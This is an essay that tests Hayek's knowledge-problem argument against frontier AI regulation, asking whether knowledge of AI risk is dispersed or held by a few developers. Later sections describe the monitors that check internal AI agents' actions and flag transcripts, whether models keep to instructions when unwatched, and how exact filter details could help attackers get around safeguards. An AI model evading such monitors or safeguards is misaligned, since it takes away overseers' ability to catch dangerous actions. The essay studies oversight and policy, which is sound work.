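# Whether knowledge about frontier AI risk is dispersed or concentrated in a few labs

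## Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics against central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave it its best-known form in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody can direct a whole economy well from one place, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and never comes together in a single mind. Hayek wrote the essay as part of a dispute about socialism, but critics of regulation of all kinds have used its argument for decades, as the economist Daron Acemoglu noted in Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023). Opponents of AI regulation now use it too.

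The stakes are highest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called developers or labs, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers fear an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, caused by an AI system or by people using one. Those who want governments to reduce that risk usually want them to steer development, for instance by requiring tests, setting conditions for release or slowing the work down. The Hayekian objection is that no government knows enough to steer well. How far this objection applies depends on who has the relevant knowledge, and Hayek conceded more on this point than many who cite him.

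### The planners Hayek answered

Ludwig von Mises, an older Austrian economist, began the dispute over socialism about twenty-five years before Hayek's essay. He argued that common ownership of factories, land and machines would abolish the markets that set their prices, and that without prices a planner could not rationally compare different ways of producing something. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarizes his proposal as a process of trial and error in which the board would announce prices, watch where surpluses and shortages appeared, and revise the prices. If copper ran short, for example, the board would raise its price.

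Hayek began by conceding that if someone possessed all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best allocation, the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. This is the rate at which a user would exchange a little of one good for a little of the other. Suppose that a tractor works would part with a tonne of copper for anything over two tonnes of steel, while a cable factory would give up to four. A swap at three tonnes leaves both better off, so the original allocation was wasteful. A planner who knew all these rates could calculate the best allocation, in which no such swap remains.

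Hayek objected that the planner has neither the rates nor the facts behind them. Economists call such facts "data", meaning things given, and he asked to whom they are given. He criticized the economist Joseph Schumpeter for overlooking this question. Schumpeter had written that consumers, in valuing consumer goods, also value the machines and materials used to make them. Hayek replied that this follows only for a mind that knows both the consumers' valuations and all the conditions of supply, and that no such mind exists.

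Hayek also argued that every economy involves planning, in the ordinary sense of making connected decisions about resources, and that the dispute is over whether one authority or many competing individuals should do it. He described planning by organised industries, or monopoly, as a halfway point between the two. In his view, the better system is the one that makes fuller use of existing knowledge. Which system does so depends on whether it is easier to give a central authority all the scattered knowledge or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together.

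### Two kinds of knowledge

Hayek argued that the answer depends on the kind of knowledge. By scientific knowledge he meant general rules, such as how a metal behaves under heat or which of two processes yields more. These rules hold everywhere, and people can write them down and teach them. He contrasted them with local knowledge, which he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, somebody knows of a machine that stands idle part of the week, or of surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent's knowledge is almost all of temporary opportunities. Almost everyone has some local knowledge that others lack, but society benefits from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it.

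Hayek thought planners undervalued local knowledge because they underestimated the importance of change. If conditions never changed, a board could draw up one good plan and keep to it. But a factory manager must constantly work to keep costs from rising, and two managers with identical equipment can produce at very different costs. Even a highly mechanised plant relies on its surroundings to supply things nobody planned for, such as roof tiles.

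Statistics cannot carry local knowledge to the centre either. A statistician has to group items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and any of those differences may determine the right decision in a particular case. A ministry's count of three-tonne lorries, for example, omits the fact that one of them will stand empty in Leeds until Thursday. Collecting more returns does not help, because each return leaves out such details. A central planner who works from statistics must therefore find some way to leave decisions that depend on them to what Hayek called the "man on the spot".

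### What prices pass on

Leaving decisions to the man on the spot solves only part of the problem, because he sees little beyond his own surroundings, and almost any event in the world might affect what he should do. Hayek's answer was that the man can learn what he needs from prices, which show how much harder or easier the things he uses have become to get, compared with other things. He doesn't need to know about the events behind those changes, or their causes.

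Hayek used tin as his example. A new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears; it does not matter which. A few people learn of it directly and move tin towards the more urgent use. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. As the price rises, users who do not know the cause begin to economise. A cannery packs some of its fruit in glass, orders at the glassworks rise, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes, and everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, while perhaps a handful know why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system, and the producer to an engineer who watches a few dials.

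Hayek did not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and he noted that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid. The tin example shows another limit. The system is efficient because buyers can adjust to a shortage without learning its cause, but that would not help someone whose job was to stop the next mine from flooding.

### The premises, taken separately

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a paper on why software companies fail to act on ethical concerns, breaks Hayek's 1945 argument into five conditions. Knowledge is spread over many actors; much of it is local and often tacit (its holder cannot fully put it into words); circumstances change too fast for a centre to react; prices let people with little overall knowledge make compatible decisions; and institutions such as property rights and competition keep prices working. Outside economics, the argument is easier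 to judge when reduced to three premises, any of which can fail even if the others hold: many people hold the knowledge, it cannot reach a centre in time, and prices convey enough of it.

A planner can still use knowledge that is spread among many people. Census officials, for example, collect facts from millions of households and make good use of them, because the number of people in a house changes slowly and is easy to record on a form. Dispersal becomes an obstacle because of Hayek's second premise, that the facts a planner of production needs lose their meaning when compiled into tables or go out of date before they reach the planner.

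The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives a stronger version of that premise, in which the information a planner needs does not exist until people trade. Someone who sees a product selling out may discover only then that she would rather pay the price than go without, so no computer could have collected that preference beforehand. The entry concedes that Hayek may not have stated this explicitly, but the reading is fair for facts about what things are worth to people. It does not apply to a fact such as the load at which a bridge gives way, which can be discovered whether or not anyone trades.

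Without the premise about prices, the first two premises would show that central direction fails but not that any alternative succeeds. Each person would act on a few local facts without knowing the rest. Gogoll's software companies are in roughly this position. A developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after deletion, a manager knows who the users are and what could hurt them, and nothing comparable to a price brings the two facts together. Hayek recognised a related gap in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that the price system becomes ineffective when the owner of a property cannot be made to pay for the damage its use does to others, as with factory smoke and deforestation. He said that some substitute for regulation by price is necessary in such cases.

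### The concession about experts

This argument applies to local knowledge. Hayek took a different view of scientific knowledge, admitting that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command the best knowledge available. An authority can gather general rules because they do not depend on who knows them or where. For example, a chemist in the capital can know as much about a solvent's boiling point as the worker who handles it.

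Hayek attached two qualifications to this concession. The first is that it shifts the difficulty to "the problem of selecting the experts". Whoever appoints the body has to recognise expertise without necessarily having it, and a bad choice undermines everything that follows. Hayek did not pursue this because he thought his argument held even if the problem could be readily solved. The second qualification is that scientific knowledge is "only a small part of the wider problem". A planner advised by the country's best chemists would still not know about the idle lorry.

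How far that last remark applies outside its original context is debatable. Hayek was discussing how to allocate all of a society's resources, a task for which the share of local knowledge is plainly enormous. He made the answer depend largely on the relative importance of local and scientific knowledge, so scientific knowledge may predominate in some tasks. He did not say that the share of local knowledge is equally large for every decision a public authority might take.

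Hayek draws the same contrast in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), in a passage reprinted as *Engineers and Planners*. The engineer pursues a single end with a known supply of materials and can complete the whole job in his head, as a blueprint, before work begins. Hayek adds that he can do so only because the market supplies him with prices that he takes for granted. The merchant rarely sees a process through from beginning to end, and deals almost entirely in circumstances of the moment. Hayek calls it "perhaps conceivable" that a few experts could master all theoretical knowledge between them and put it at a central authority's disposal, but he writes that the merchant's sort of knowledge "will never exist otherwise than dispersed among many people". This wording is more guarded than in 1945. Hayek thinks planners go wrong when they treat a whole society as the engineer treats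 his machine.

### The argument turned on AI

The popular version of Hayek's argument leaves out the concession. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen invokes "Hayek's Knowledge Problem" and declares that the centre of an economic system "knows nothing"; elsewhere he opposes any deceleration of AI. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* is closer to Hayek's original target, since a state that owned and ran the AI industry would be directing production. A safety requirement is different, because Hayek opposed the central direction of an economy, not every general rule. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that banning poisonous substances, or requiring special precautions in their use, was fully compatible with competition.

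Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a more careful, scholarly case in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislatures should mostly refrain from writing laws for particular technologies and let courts apply the general common law of injury, contract and fraud. For example, to regulate self-driving cars, lawmakers would need scientific information about sensors and algorithms, but also knowledge of local traffic habits, road quality, weather, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience. Like Hayek, he accepts that an authority could in theory collect the scientific information, but he considers the rest unattainable even in principle. This is persuasive for the laws he chiefly discusses, which deal with deepfakes, manipulative interface design, automated decisions and data sharing, where much depends on what different people value. The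 argument applies less clearly to a catastrophe, which hardly anyone wants and where the pressing uncertainty is about what an AI system can do.

Advocates of steering can reply that preventing an AI catastrophe depends mainly on scientific and technical knowledge of what a model can do, how it behaves under test, and whether its safeguards hold. A handful of developers have that knowledge, and Hayek granted that experts can command knowledge of this kind. His argument, they can argue, therefore gives no reason to expect steering to fail. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) supports part of this reply. According to the paper, AI companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary and might manipulate what they share, much as banks game stress tests. Regulators in other fields routinely get past such secrecy by inspecting drug factories or demanding a company's financial records,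 but there the state has already decided what it is entitled to see.

The reply depends on two separate claims, that the knowledge is scientific and that few people hold it. Dickinson's description of the technology companies shows how the second can be true without the first. He writes that the most relevant information concerns how users behave, how engineers adjust algorithms once a product is in use, and how companies weigh one aim against another. A few large companies hold all of this information, yet he calls it local, tacit and hard to transfer to the state. If he is right, a government could know exactly which companies hold the information and still be unable to obtain it.

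## How to test where a piece of knowledge belongs

Whether a government could use the knowledge that Dickinson attributes to technology companies depends on how many companies have it, whether they can pass it on, how long it stays true and whether they want to share it. Because the answers vary by kind of knowledge, it makes sense to start from a particular decision, list what the decision-maker would need to know, and examine each item separately.

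### What a judgement about AI catastrophe draws on

Someone who has to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, or what precautions to demand, needs at least six kinds of knowledge:

- what models can do, such as whether one can find unknown flaws in software or guide a novice through making a pathogen;
- how they behave in use, for example whether a model keeps to its instructions during a long task that nobody is watching;
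- how good the safeguards are, meaning the refusals, monitoring and security that should prevent dangerous uses or theft of the model;
- who is trying to misuse them, and with what skill and money;
- how vulnerable particular targets are, down to whether a given hospital has updated its servers;
- what people would gain or lose, both from AI and from restrictions on it.

The first five bear mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the last on how much it is worth giving up to prevent one. Most decisions draw on several at once. Suppose a developer's new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The developer can measure that skill, but the danger of releasing the model also depends on how many hospitals and water companies run software with security flaws. Their own technicians are more likely to know that, so the developer could know more about the model than anyone else and still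 not know enough to decide.

### Four questions

For each kind of knowledge, four questions help to establish whether an authority could use it:

1. How many people or organisations hold it?
2. Can they put it into words or data?
3. How fast does it go stale?
4. Does the holder gain by telling?

The more holders there are, the harder it is to find and ask them all. Hayek described an extreme case in a 1935 essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, arguing that a planner who wanted to match a market's efficiency would have to distinguish almost as many types of goods as there were individual objects. At the other extreme, there may be no holders because nobody has found the answer yet.

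If the holders can record their knowledge, an authority can in principle receive it. The record can be data as well as words, because a recording can capture things that the person recorded could not describe. It must arrive before the knowledge goes out of date, because after that even a complete and accurate report is useless.

Those who would lose by sharing their knowledge may keep quiet, delay or lie. Their incentives can also change over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes experts whom AI companies pay to check and correct their systems' answers. Each expert has good reason to take the high wage before the skill loses its value. But every solution an expert records helps to turn a private skill into something the company can copy, so together the experts end the scarcity that earned them high wages.

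The answers do not add up to a score, because one bad answer can outweigh the rest. A door code that changes every minute is easy to write down, and a single guard may know it, but it is useless to an inspector who reads it in a report the next day. Different bad answers also call for different remedies. A law can force a company to hand over a document it would rather keep, but it cannot force an engineer to write down a skill she cannot describe.

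### Tacit knowledge

People often find it hard to tell whether they, or others, can put what they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she does it.

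Polanyi traced this to two ways of being aware of something. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his awareness of the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Skilled people rely on many details this way, so they cannot list them, and concentrating on them spoils the performance. Polanyi found that expert judgement works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to her until she learns to apply it at the bedside.

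People do teach each other to ride bicycles and diagnose diseases. Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions leave a gap, and the pupil has to discover for herself what the teacher could not tell her. He also granted that researchers can make part of a skill explicit by studying its component movements, although learning these one by one does not teach someone how to combine them. Tacit knowledge can therefore pass from one person to another, but usually slowly and through practice.

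Experts can also report a conclusion without being able to explain it. Polanyi mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a man named Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. Investigators could use that identification even if Fuchs could not say what had convinced him. Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle for a decision-maker who needs only the expert's conclusion and has reason to trust the expert.

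Whether knowledge can be put into words doesn't depend on how many people have it. Many people can ride a bicycle, but hardly any of them could write down how, while the only person who knows the combination of a safe can pass it on in ten seconds. Secrecy is a separate matter, since that person may be able to reveal the combination but refuse.

### Two of Hayek's cases

Suppose a tramp steamer, a cargo ship that goes wherever it can find freight, is about to leave Antwerp for Lisbon half empty. Perhaps three people know this: the captain, the ship's agent in the port, and one of the shippers Hayek described. The fact could be sent in a telegram, so it isn't tacit, but it becomes worthless when the ship sails. The agent wants the hold full, so he gains by spreading the news, while the shipper profits from it only until his rivals hear.

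A planner who cared only about this ship could ask the people who know about it. Hayek's planner had to fill every ship in every port, every week, and would have needed to ask different people each time. The number of people who hold the relevant knowledge therefore depends on the decision, and may be three for one voyage and many thousands for a country's shipping. When the decision must also be made within a few days, there is a good case for leaving it to people in the port. But better communications could weaken that case, because a live database can handle facts that are easy to express and soon out of date.

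A technique that only specialists know, such as a way of welding a difficult alloy, may be known to a few dozen people, and others in the trade could name them. The method will work as well next year as it does today. Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* contrasts scientific discoveries, which concern lasting features of the world and have ample time to prove their value, with the circumstances that competition reveals, which are mostly useful for a short time. Whether the specialists gain by sharing the method depends on their employer. A university researcher benefits from publishing it, while a company that has kept it from competitors would lose by doing so.

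The specialists can put only part of the technique into words. They can write down the temperatures and the order of the steps, but a ministry could print that welding manual and still have nobody who knew what to do when a joint cracked. Hayek observed in the 1935 essay that most of the technical knowledge people use does not exist in such a ready-made form. It consists in a "technique of thought" that enables an engineer to find new solutions quickly when circumstances change.

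In the same essay, Hayek called it absurd to think that one person or a very few could hold all the technical knowledge a planned economy would need. That is compatible with his later concession about experts, because here he meant every technique in every industry, which a handful of people would have had to combine in one set of equations. In a single field, an authority can hire some of the specialists and gain their technique of thought. Hiring the shipper who fills empty steamers would not work, because he hears of empty holds only while he stays in the port.

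### When central ownership pays

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a mathematical model in which the case for central control depends on whether local knowledge can move. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns her own. All three then choose how much effort to put in, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so each party makes it only if they expect a share of the results. Ownership affects those shares because it determines what each party could earn without the others.

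The answer depends on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. A λ of 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share, between 0 and 1, of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still realise if she ran her café without headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties might join. In half of the orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, because the managers cannot team up without headquarters. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés.

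Suppose that an extra hour of her effort is worth €12 when she and headquarters run her café together, and that α is 0.5, so that the hour is worth €6 when she works alone. If she owns the café, the parts of her reward that depend on ownership come to a sixth of €12 plus half of €6, which is €5. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on. She receives only the sixth, but coordination has multiplied the amount by λ, so she gets €2 times λ. This exceeds €5 when λ is above 2.5. In general, central ownership gives the managers the stronger incentive when

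λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership yields more in total whenever this condition holds. At α = 0 any coordination gain is enough, while at α = 1 the gain must be more than fourfold. The condition is not necessary, because central ownership can also yield more at a lower λ if headquarters' effort matters enough.

The result reverses when knowledge cannot be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each manager has local knowledge she cannot hand over, and that her café is worth nothing without it. Headquarters can still own both cafés, but when it deals with one manager alone, the other café is useless because its manager's knowledge is missing. The coordination gain therefore no longer affects the comparison. In the example, the manager's reward falls to €2 under central ownership, against €5 if she owns the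 café, and headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is then better however large λ is. Assuming that a café is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge is strong, since a real café whose owner did not know the neighbourhood would presumably still sell some coffee. In that case, a large enough coordination gain might make central ownership better again.

Headquarters might also receive more information than it can use. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership requires a higher λ when headquarters can process information from only some of the cafés. For ten identical cafés with α at 0.5, λ must be above about 1.6 if headquarters can process all ten, and above about 3.2 if it can process only five.

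The model is about who owns the assets used in production, so it does not directly apply to regulation. A safety regulator does not own the business or share in its proceeds, and the potential victims of an AI catastrophe do not take part in the bargaining. Knowledge also differs from an asset such as an oven, because a developer that sends its test results to a regulator still has them. The formula therefore cannot show whether a regulator should overrule a developer. The model does offer regulators a more general lesson, which is that even a very large benefit from central decisions may be unattainable if the centre cannot get the knowledge it needs.

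### Whether AI removes the problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is strengthening the case for central control by making local knowledge transferable. Software can digitise old archives and business records. AI systems can learn skills from vehicle data or from transcripts of experts at work, and they can find patterns that no person could list, as in fraud detection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's headquarters, with detailed data from its tills, can now know more than a shopkeeper on the spot about Hayek's own examples of local knowledge, such as half-filled journeys and surplus stock.

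Some companies began to centralise in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, managers at Mrs. Fields Cookies worked from a computer system that used live forecasts of customer numbers to schedule dough mixing, baking and free samples. Across American retail, the share of the four largest firms has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their account. It can't show more than that, because large chains have other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers.

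They also accept that systems trained on past data handle common cases well but can fail on rare ones, where errors that affect safety matter most. This limit matters more for AI catastrophes, which have no past record to learn from, than for a chain of cookie shops with years of sales data.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* answers them with Hayek's point, from a 1968 lecture, that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. Sony's own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead with the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. According to the Institute, no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because they came to want one partly because it existed. Prices reflect the outcomes of such ventures, so a planner who replaced them would have no outcomes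 to observe. Acemoglu, in his Project Syndicate essay, likewise stresses that Hayek cared as much about how information is created as about how it is used. He adds that AI may itself concentrate information in a few companies, in which case keeping it decentralised could require regulation.

The Institute also doubts that AI can take over tacit judgement, such as that of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. Choosing what to record from such meetings as training data already requires some of the judgement that the system is meant to learn. But the Institute concedes that self-driving cars now drive well, although Polanyi held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Polanyi may still have been right about theory, since data can transfer a skill that words cannot. *The Hayekian knowledge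 problem is epistemic, not computational*, a short note that broadly sides with Hayek, acknowledges that tacit knowledge may be a "god of the gaps", which shrinks as algorithms take over one field after another. The note also attributes Soviet planning failures as much to lying about output and gaming targets as to limited computing power, and more computing power would not by itself stop the lying.

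Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute over discovery. Hayek said in 1968 that one could test the theory of competition in an artificial setting where the observer already knew all the facts, but that the result would be of little interest. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* runs into this difficulty. Its simulation compares different ways of allocating resources, but the paper acknowledges that it does not yet pose a common discovery problem.

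The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. As a reader commented beneath the Cosmos Institute essay, its arguments count against a totally planned economy, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict only a much more centralised one. Preventing an AI catastrophe requires less centralisation than either. Prices matter most for discovering what people would gain or lose from AI, because some of their wants will form only as products appear. Experiments can reveal what a model can do and whether a safeguard holds, much as they can reveal how much load a bridge can bear. Hayek counted science, alongside competition, as a discovery procedure, and a government that wants to use scientific findings about AI has to know who can run the experiments and who sees the results.

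## What only the developers know, and for how long

Developers often have models that they use or test internally but have not released, and until release only they can run experiments to measure what those models can do. Much of what they know about safeguards and misuse stays private even after release, because it is in their own test reports and records.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

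On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal-only model had written. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public, so a typical result needed no extraordinary resources once the model existed.

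Some of the results may be wrong. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Even if only those results are correct, OpenAI had a model that could produce research-level proofs in bulk, and nobody else could examine it.

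Outsiders learned of this in stages. In September, OpenAI announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not name them, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians could not read the results for some weeks, until OpenAI released the manuscripts in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release also included ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing time and statistics on attempted problems. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI still did not publish the prompts or the model's name. Mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model, but the proof doesn't show them how the model would handle a different question.

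The episode was not unusual. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model in February on ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. In May, OpenAI shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics, one of them from an unreleased research version of a model.

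Some mathematicians want developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made this request in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It surveyed mathematicians after OpenAI's September announcement and received over 600 replies. Constantin reports that the panel feared a "two-tier system" in which the labs get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists, and that it is working to release the model responsibly.

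AGMAI's request makes sense for mathematics, where the harm lies in shutting out other researchers, but it would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities. If a developer stopped checking whether its unreleased models could break into computer networks, it would know less about them and outsiders would learn nothing. Someone worried about a catastrophe would want the developer to run more of these tests and share the results with someone else.

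A single team within a company may be the first to know what its models can do. According to a remark quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, people at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but even many researchers at OpenAI were surprised when one of its experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An authority that asks a company what its models can do may therefore have to find the right team, and ask again a few weeks later.

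### How much of the research AI does

Developers also know best how much of the work of building new AI systems is done by existing ones. If that share grows, models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. One such benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A model with a high score could help a research team, but finding out how much of the team's work it does requires looking at the team's records.

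Anthropic did this for its own staff and published the result in September 2026 as the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated Claude, its family of AI models, at AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

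Outsiders could not have produced the figure because it depends on Anthropic's internal work records. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including messages on Slack, its office chat system, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the finest tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

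An independent researcher would need the same messages and documents to check the 26% figure. There is some reason to doubt it, since Claude was in effect grading its own work. If Claude consistently overrates AI's contribution, 26% is too high, although the rise since February could still be real if the bias stayed the same. The figure also depends on which tasks Anthropic sampled and how it weighted them. Comparing Anthropic with another developer would require that developer to apply the same procedure to its own records.

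Anthropic released other figures that only it could collect. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions in a month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic's engineers can read the transcripts to find out how many of the blocked actions were dangerous and how many were harmless, but outside readers can't work that out from the counts.

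Anthropic said it would keep publishing such measurements to narrow the gap between what labs and the public know about AI development (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). It also wrote that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI down (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These disclosures count against the idea that a company's knowledge of its own work is too local to pass on. Anthropic reduced thousands of chat messages to a few percentages that a minister could read quickly, but it chose the measure, the sample and the publication date itself.

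### What staff know about safeguards

The best-known claim that developers hold private knowledge of their safeguards comes from people who worked for them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely various kinds of harm are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. (Some governments have since passed disclosure laws.)

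Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had previously worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI, and Nanda was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

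The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They said ordinary whistleblower protection helped little because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism that respects trade secrets, and not to punish staff who make confidential information public after other routes have failed.

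The letter is limited evidence because Hilton and colleagues gave no example of a withheld fact, so a reader cannot tell from it how large the gap was. Nearly all of them also knew the same company. But they were in a position to know, and the basic claim is hard to dispute. A developer's security staff, for instance, must know more than outsiders about how someone might steal its models.

Some of this knowledge may never appear in a document. Suppose a company states publicly that it tested a filter against requests for help with pathogens. The engineer who ran the tests may know that she had two days and tried only requests in English. An inspector could miss this when reading the test report but might learn it from a few minutes' talk with the engineer. The protected route to regulators that the signatories demand would make that conversation easier.

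Companies also have a good reason to keep details of their safeguards from the public, since an attacker could use an exact description of a filter to get around it. But that is a reason to share the details with only a small number of trusted people, not to withhold them entirely.

### Misuse, seen from the logs

Usage logs record what users ask a model to do and what it does in response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude for an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Each target could at best notice an intruder on its own network, but Anthropic could see the same set of users attacking all of them because every request passed through its systems. A single request in such a campaign may look like routine security work, and the purpose becomes clear only when somebody reads many requests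 together.

Developers can also learn a good deal about ordinary use from their logs. Anthropic (2026) measured how people used Claude by having the model answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. The questions covered the skills of the user and the AI, how complex the tasks were, how much autonomy users gave Claude, how often it succeeded, and whether people were using it for work, study or personal purposes. A national statistics office would need a large survey to learn as much, and would have to rely on people's memory of what they did.

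The knowledge users bring to a model is largely local, the kind Dickinson thinks a state can hardly obtain. When people use the model, they write down part of this dispersed knowledge and send it to one company. The developer's position resembles that of Walmart's headquarters, which has till data on what customers bought, except that transcripts may also record people's reasons.

A summary of the logs still omits most of what is in them, as Hayek said of official statistics. Anthropic's categories, for example, would not separate a chemist from someone impersonating one. The logs themselves also lack some information relevant to misuse. If an attacker uses two companies' models, each company has a record of only part of the attack, and neither sees what happens on the victim's network after the attacker leaves the chat. The victim has that information, so a full account of an attack usually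 requires both the companies' logs and information from the victim.

### How much the developers disclose

Test results, monitoring counts and logs already exist as text or data, so the companies could share them. How much they publish is therefore a fair measure of their willingness to share. Since 2023, researchers have tried to score how much companies disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are the general-purpose models, including frontier models, on which companies build AI products.

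The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items of information it makes public. The researchers choose the items and the companies, gather what each company has disclosed, score it, and let the company contest the result. In the latest edition, 34 items cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

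| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own search for six | Revised 100 |

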